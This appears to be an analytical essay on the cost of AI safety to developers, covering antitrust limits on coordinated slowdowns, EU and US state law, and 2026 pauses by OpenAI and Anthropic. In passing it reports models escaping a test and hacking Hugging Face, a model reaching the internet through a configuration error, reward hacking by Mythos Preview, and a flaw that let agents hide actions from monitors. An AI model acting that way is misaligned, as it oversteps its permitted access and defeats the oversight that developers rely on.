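| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. | Low, because the developers have agreed nothing. |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a safety test. | High, because courts may condemn it automatically. |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, and all of them pause when the auditor reports a failure. | Uncertain. It still restricts output jointly, but independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. |
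| A law requires the pause. | None. |

The first row also covers the earlier example of two developers who each kept a safety check as long as they saw the other keeping theirs. Courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination as a violation of Section 1, so the developers' legal risk is fairly low if they never turn it into an agreement.

An agreement between rivals may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor work. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption for AI, though many wanted guidance from the government.

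When Amodei published his plan on September 12, 2026, he asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers discuss slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported him that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the case shows that developers face a legal risk even if the government approves of their actions.

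Officials have mostly said that existing law leaves room for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and suggests it as a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports. The statement wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and limits damages, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

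Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026 and, less than a month later, withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, Lent and Schwartz (2026) think the two events show both the value and the limits of such guidance. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

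Antitrust law is therefore the biggest obstacle when safety requires a delay. Developers can probably defend a common safety test that adds 1% to their costs, but would find it much harder to defend an agreement to hold back their models for two months. Yet developers in a close race are the least able to accept a long delay alone. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the firms that release early because they fear each other would want this kind of agreement.

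### What does the law require in December 2026?

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, so American and Chinese companies must also comply if they sell these models in the EU. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

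If a safety method costs a large developer 1% of its revenue each year, the maximum fine is three times what the developer would save each year by dropping the method. That fine would deter a purely selfish developer only if the chance of paying it each year were more than one in three. If the method costs more than 3% of revenue, the fine alone could not deter such a developer even if regulators caught it every year.

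The main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Alexander's summary, they mainly require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, test for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. They also protect employees who report violations. As passed in 2025, SB 53 limited fines to $1 million per violation, far less than the $25 million Alexander allowed for testing. A developer that cared only about the fine might find it cheaper to break the law, although it would also risk its reputation and further penalties.

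These state laws equalise the cost of reporting more than the cost of safety. One developer can publish a policy that promises to screen every answer, while another publishes one that promises only occasional tests, and the first has a much larger alignment tax.

Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't force a reluctant rival to pay for anything. The administration has also tried to weaken state rules. It set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the FTC proposed a policy under which federal rules would override some of them. But *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that none of these measures is a statute.

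The most relevant federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, every large American developer would have the same minimum duties.

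The bill's prospects may have changed since October, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They also won full control of six more state governments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters want action on AI but that states may move faster than Congress.

The premise that no law binds every rival is therefore out of date for light duties such as publishing a policy or reporting an accident, at least among large developers that sell in Europe or the United States. It is still mostly true for more demanding ones. European regulators might decide that a model without a good filter breaks the duty to reduce serious risks, but neither the European nor the state rules require a particular filter or a fixed delay before release. A developer that adds a 1% safety check, or waits two months to finish its tests, still can't count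 on its rivals having to do the same.

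## What have AI developers done when safety cost them something?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some product development to do safety work that no law forced their rivals to match. Both companies stopped some training and moved engineers off new products, and OpenAI scrapped a model shortly before its planned release. If the strict claim is right, the two companies should soon have abandoned these measures or begun to fall behind their rivals.

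Both companies published accounts of what they had stopped. The fullest are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated settings, called training environments, and learns from the rewards it gets.

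| When in 2026 | What the developer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. | It resumed from an earlier version of the model. |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. | It flagged over 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them. |
| April to early summer | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. | Most teams had met the conditions for going back by early summer. |
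| July–August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. | It restarted the largest run on August 28. |
| August | Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. | It had resumed most of this work by August 31. |
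| September 20 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. | It resumed on October 1, after 11 days. |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. |

### What did the pauses cost OpenAI?

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI kept working on other research and on customer products during the pause. Even so, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

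OpenAI gave no total, but it estimated that one continuing expense, its new system for monitoring AI agents, uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If that activity took up 30% of OpenAI's computers, the monitoring would need another 6%. This is a much larger tax than the 1% safety check, and OpenAI's rivals didn't have to run similar monitoring.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help, and it slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

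OpenAI took a competitive risk by pausing training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that only days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was a bad time to fall behind. Anthropic revealed on August 31 that it had paused some of its training too, but OpenAI may not have known this when it decided to pause.

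OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. It had warned in *Path to Astra* that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers notice an interrupted task much more easily than a 1% price rise, so the interruptions may have been a bigger commercial risk than the cost of the monitoring.

The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and they found several ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI also cut off internet access for the models in training, according to The Straits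 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress while an evenly matched rival kept going, and either could have finished up to six months before the other, OpenAI's chance of finishing first would have fallen from 50% to about 43%. The real effect was presumably smaller, because much of OpenAI's work continued.

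During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Astra had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The replacement came out two and a half to seven weeks after Astra's planned release, depending on when in October that was.

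This decision probably served OpenAI's commercial interests as well. A customer who asks an AI agent to edit one file doesn't want it to change ten others, so a model that stays within its instructions is a better product. In Dafoe's terms, part of the delay went toward performance, and only the rest toward residual safety. OpenAI was also under political pressure. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

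### Did Anthropic act only after an accident?

Anthropic took several of its measures before the public knew of any accident. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task properly, and Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it had learned to do it.

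By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The April freeze gave Anthropic time to rebuild the whole system.

The 150 engineers Anthropic moved were a noticeable part of the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The engineers were about 3% of that workforce, and probably a larger share of Anthropic's workforce in April.

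These decisions count against the strict claim, because Anthropic accepted an alignment tax well above zero when no scandal was forcing it to. But it also had selfish reasons. Reward hacking and broken training tasks make a model less useful, and better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Anthropic also published its account a month after admitting that its models had broken into real computer systems, when it had an obvious reason to emphasise its earlier care.

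Anthropic's August pauses were a reaction to those break-ins. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic started checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and confirms that the disclosure prompted its investigation. This was the opposite of a race to the bottom, since one developer's openness made its rival more careful.

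Meta delayed a model in its Muse series too. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns in September, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat. Meta can afford a delay more easily than most developers because of its advertising profits.

None of these companies stopped development altogether. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training and slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

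### Did customers or investors punish them?

Anthropic's revenue kept growing, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The 2026 period includes the April freeze and the months when product engineers were working on security. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, thezvi reports.

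These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth slowed from almost 150% a quarter to 45%, though Anthropic still sold more in three months than in the previous six. The blogger attributes the slowdown mainly to models that compared badly with its rivals'. The April freeze could have contributed, since a month without new training environments might have weakened the summer's models. But this is a guess, and OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the same quarter despite its own pauses.

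Fast growth also makes lost sales hard to see. Suppose safety work had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue. Without that work, revenue would have been about $17.7 billion and would have grown by 53% instead of 45%. An outsider couldn't tell from the accounts whether growth without the safety work would have been 45% or 53%.

OpenAI seems to have recovered quickly from scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the replacement beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. By then OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from the $852 billion Reuters reported for March. It had delayed its public share sale until 2027, but investors evidently didn't think two pauses and a scrapped model had ruined the company.

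Anthropic's accounts also give an idea of how large a tax it could afford. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, a profit of about $1.8 billion on costs of about $15 billion. If its sales stayed the same, a safety method that raised all its costs by 1% would cost about $150 million, or 8% of that profit. A 12% rise would wipe out nearly all the profit, and a 20% rise would lead to a loss of about $1.1 billion a quarter.

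Anthropic could cover even that loss for decades if nothing else changed, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has committed to spending much more than that on computing, so not all of the money is spare. A smaller developer with the same margin and no such reserve would have to drop the 20% method much sooner.

A pause is also easier to survive than a permanent tax, because it sets a developer back once, while a tax on every answer slows the developer down for as long as it uses the method. Suppose two equal firms double in size every year and one loses 25 days. That firm will stay at about 95% of its rival's size, because both keep growing at the same rate. If both grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue, which rose almost fourteenfold in a year, the figure would be about 84%.

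The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading developer can survive a delay of a few weeks, but weaker evidence about whether it can survive a permanent burden. OpenAI's 20% monitoring is a better test of that, but the company announced it only in August.

### Which promises did developers take back?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it was replaced with a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside reviews in certain cases, and recommendations for the whole industry.

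Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes sense in a race, where a developer can safely delay only if it has a clear lead.

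Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the critics' case. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its pause commitment, and investors valued it at $380 billion in the month it withdrew the commitment. A pause that cost 1% of the company's value would have cost $40 million at first and $3.8 billion later. But a cost that grows in proportion to the company's value is no harder to afford, so the increase can't fully explain why Anthropic withdrew the commitment.

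The promise had probably also become more likely to take effect. Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic 10% of its value. If there is a 1% chance that the company will ever have to pause, the promise costs it 0.1% of its value on average. If more capable models raise that chance to 50%, the expected tax from the same promise rises to 5%, fifty times as much. A developer that makes a promise when its expected cost is low and withdraws it when that cost rises is behaving as the graded claim predicts.

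Anthropic still paused its riskier training environments six months after dropping the promise. The expected length of a pause may explain both decisions. In August, Anthropic could expect to resume once it had built better monitoring, whereas the promise could have stopped its training until the safety problem was solved, even if every rival kept going.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

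The clause limits how far OpenAI would lower its standards, but it lets the least careful developer influence them. If a rival's safeguards scored 40 out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80, OpenAI could go down to 41 and still be more protective. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could bring them all down to about its level.

In 2026, OpenAI raised its safety requirements. It was rewriting its safety framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work whenever continuing posed an unacceptable safety risk. The statement doesn't mention rivals, but it lets OpenAI decide which risks are unacceptable.

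Developers can also cut back on safety work without withdrawing a promise. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, which may explain some of the reduction. Whatever the reason, OpenAI still tested the models, so this is better evidence for the graded claim than for the strict one.

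### Do developers say that competition is forcing them?

Leaders and employees of AI companies say they feel competitive pressure. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting independent evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he made the wider slowdown in his plan depend on agreements with others. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors much the same in its share filing.

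Employees of the leading AI developers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff signed, and that the letter calls for greater coordination on pacing. The company says it already puts safety before speed internally, but that stopping a race to the bottom across the industry needs governments and other companies. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for stopping that race as soon as possible.

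The letter was less clear about what developers should do with the extra time. One commenter quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* thought the letter's aims were fine but "a little vague". The commenter wanted to use a slowdown to better understand models' inner workings and to build up experienced independent auditors.

In its share filing, Anthropic warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to build better AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic admits new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. If all this is right, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it alone delays automated research for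 long for the sake of safety.

Share filings are a poor guide to what a company fears, though. Jay Ritter, an expert on public share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have good reason to mention every conceivable danger, because investors may sue over one they left out.

The calls for coordination may also be partly self-serving. A developer that says it can slow down only if everyone else does has an excuse to keep going, and an agreed slowdown could stop smaller rivals from catching up. But even taken at their word, the developers are making the graded claim, since they want help with a long slowdown and have already managed short ones without an agreement.

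### Would anyone notice if a developer dropped a safety method?

Companies announce their pauses, but they have little reason to announce that they dropped a safety method or never adopted it. A list of public decisions therefore probably makes developers look more willing to accept losses for safety than they are.

Some safeguards lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This seems to have been an oversight rather than an attempt to save money. But outsiders would have been no more likely to notice if Anthropic had switched the filters off to save 1% of its computing costs.

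Speed can also weaken a safety method that a developer keeps. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged a training environment as faulty, a person had to decide whether the problem was real. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use too long. By spring, it was also finding faults faster than it could fix them. The checks became less effective as Anthropic built more environments, even though it never decided to check them less carefully.

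Even the developers may not know how well their safeguards work. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that behind the break-ins. METR and the research group Redwood Research found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times. A developer can therefore make all the sacrifices a safety method requires and get less safety from it than it thinks.

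The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, known as Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic may be giving up substantial revenue for safety, or the model may not be worth selling, so counting the decision as a sacrifice could give the company too much credit.

The record also comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise billions of dollars and whose accidents make the news. A struggling developer has less money for safety and gets less attention when it cuts back. If it decided it couldn't afford monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's, it would have nothing to pause and no reason to publish anything.
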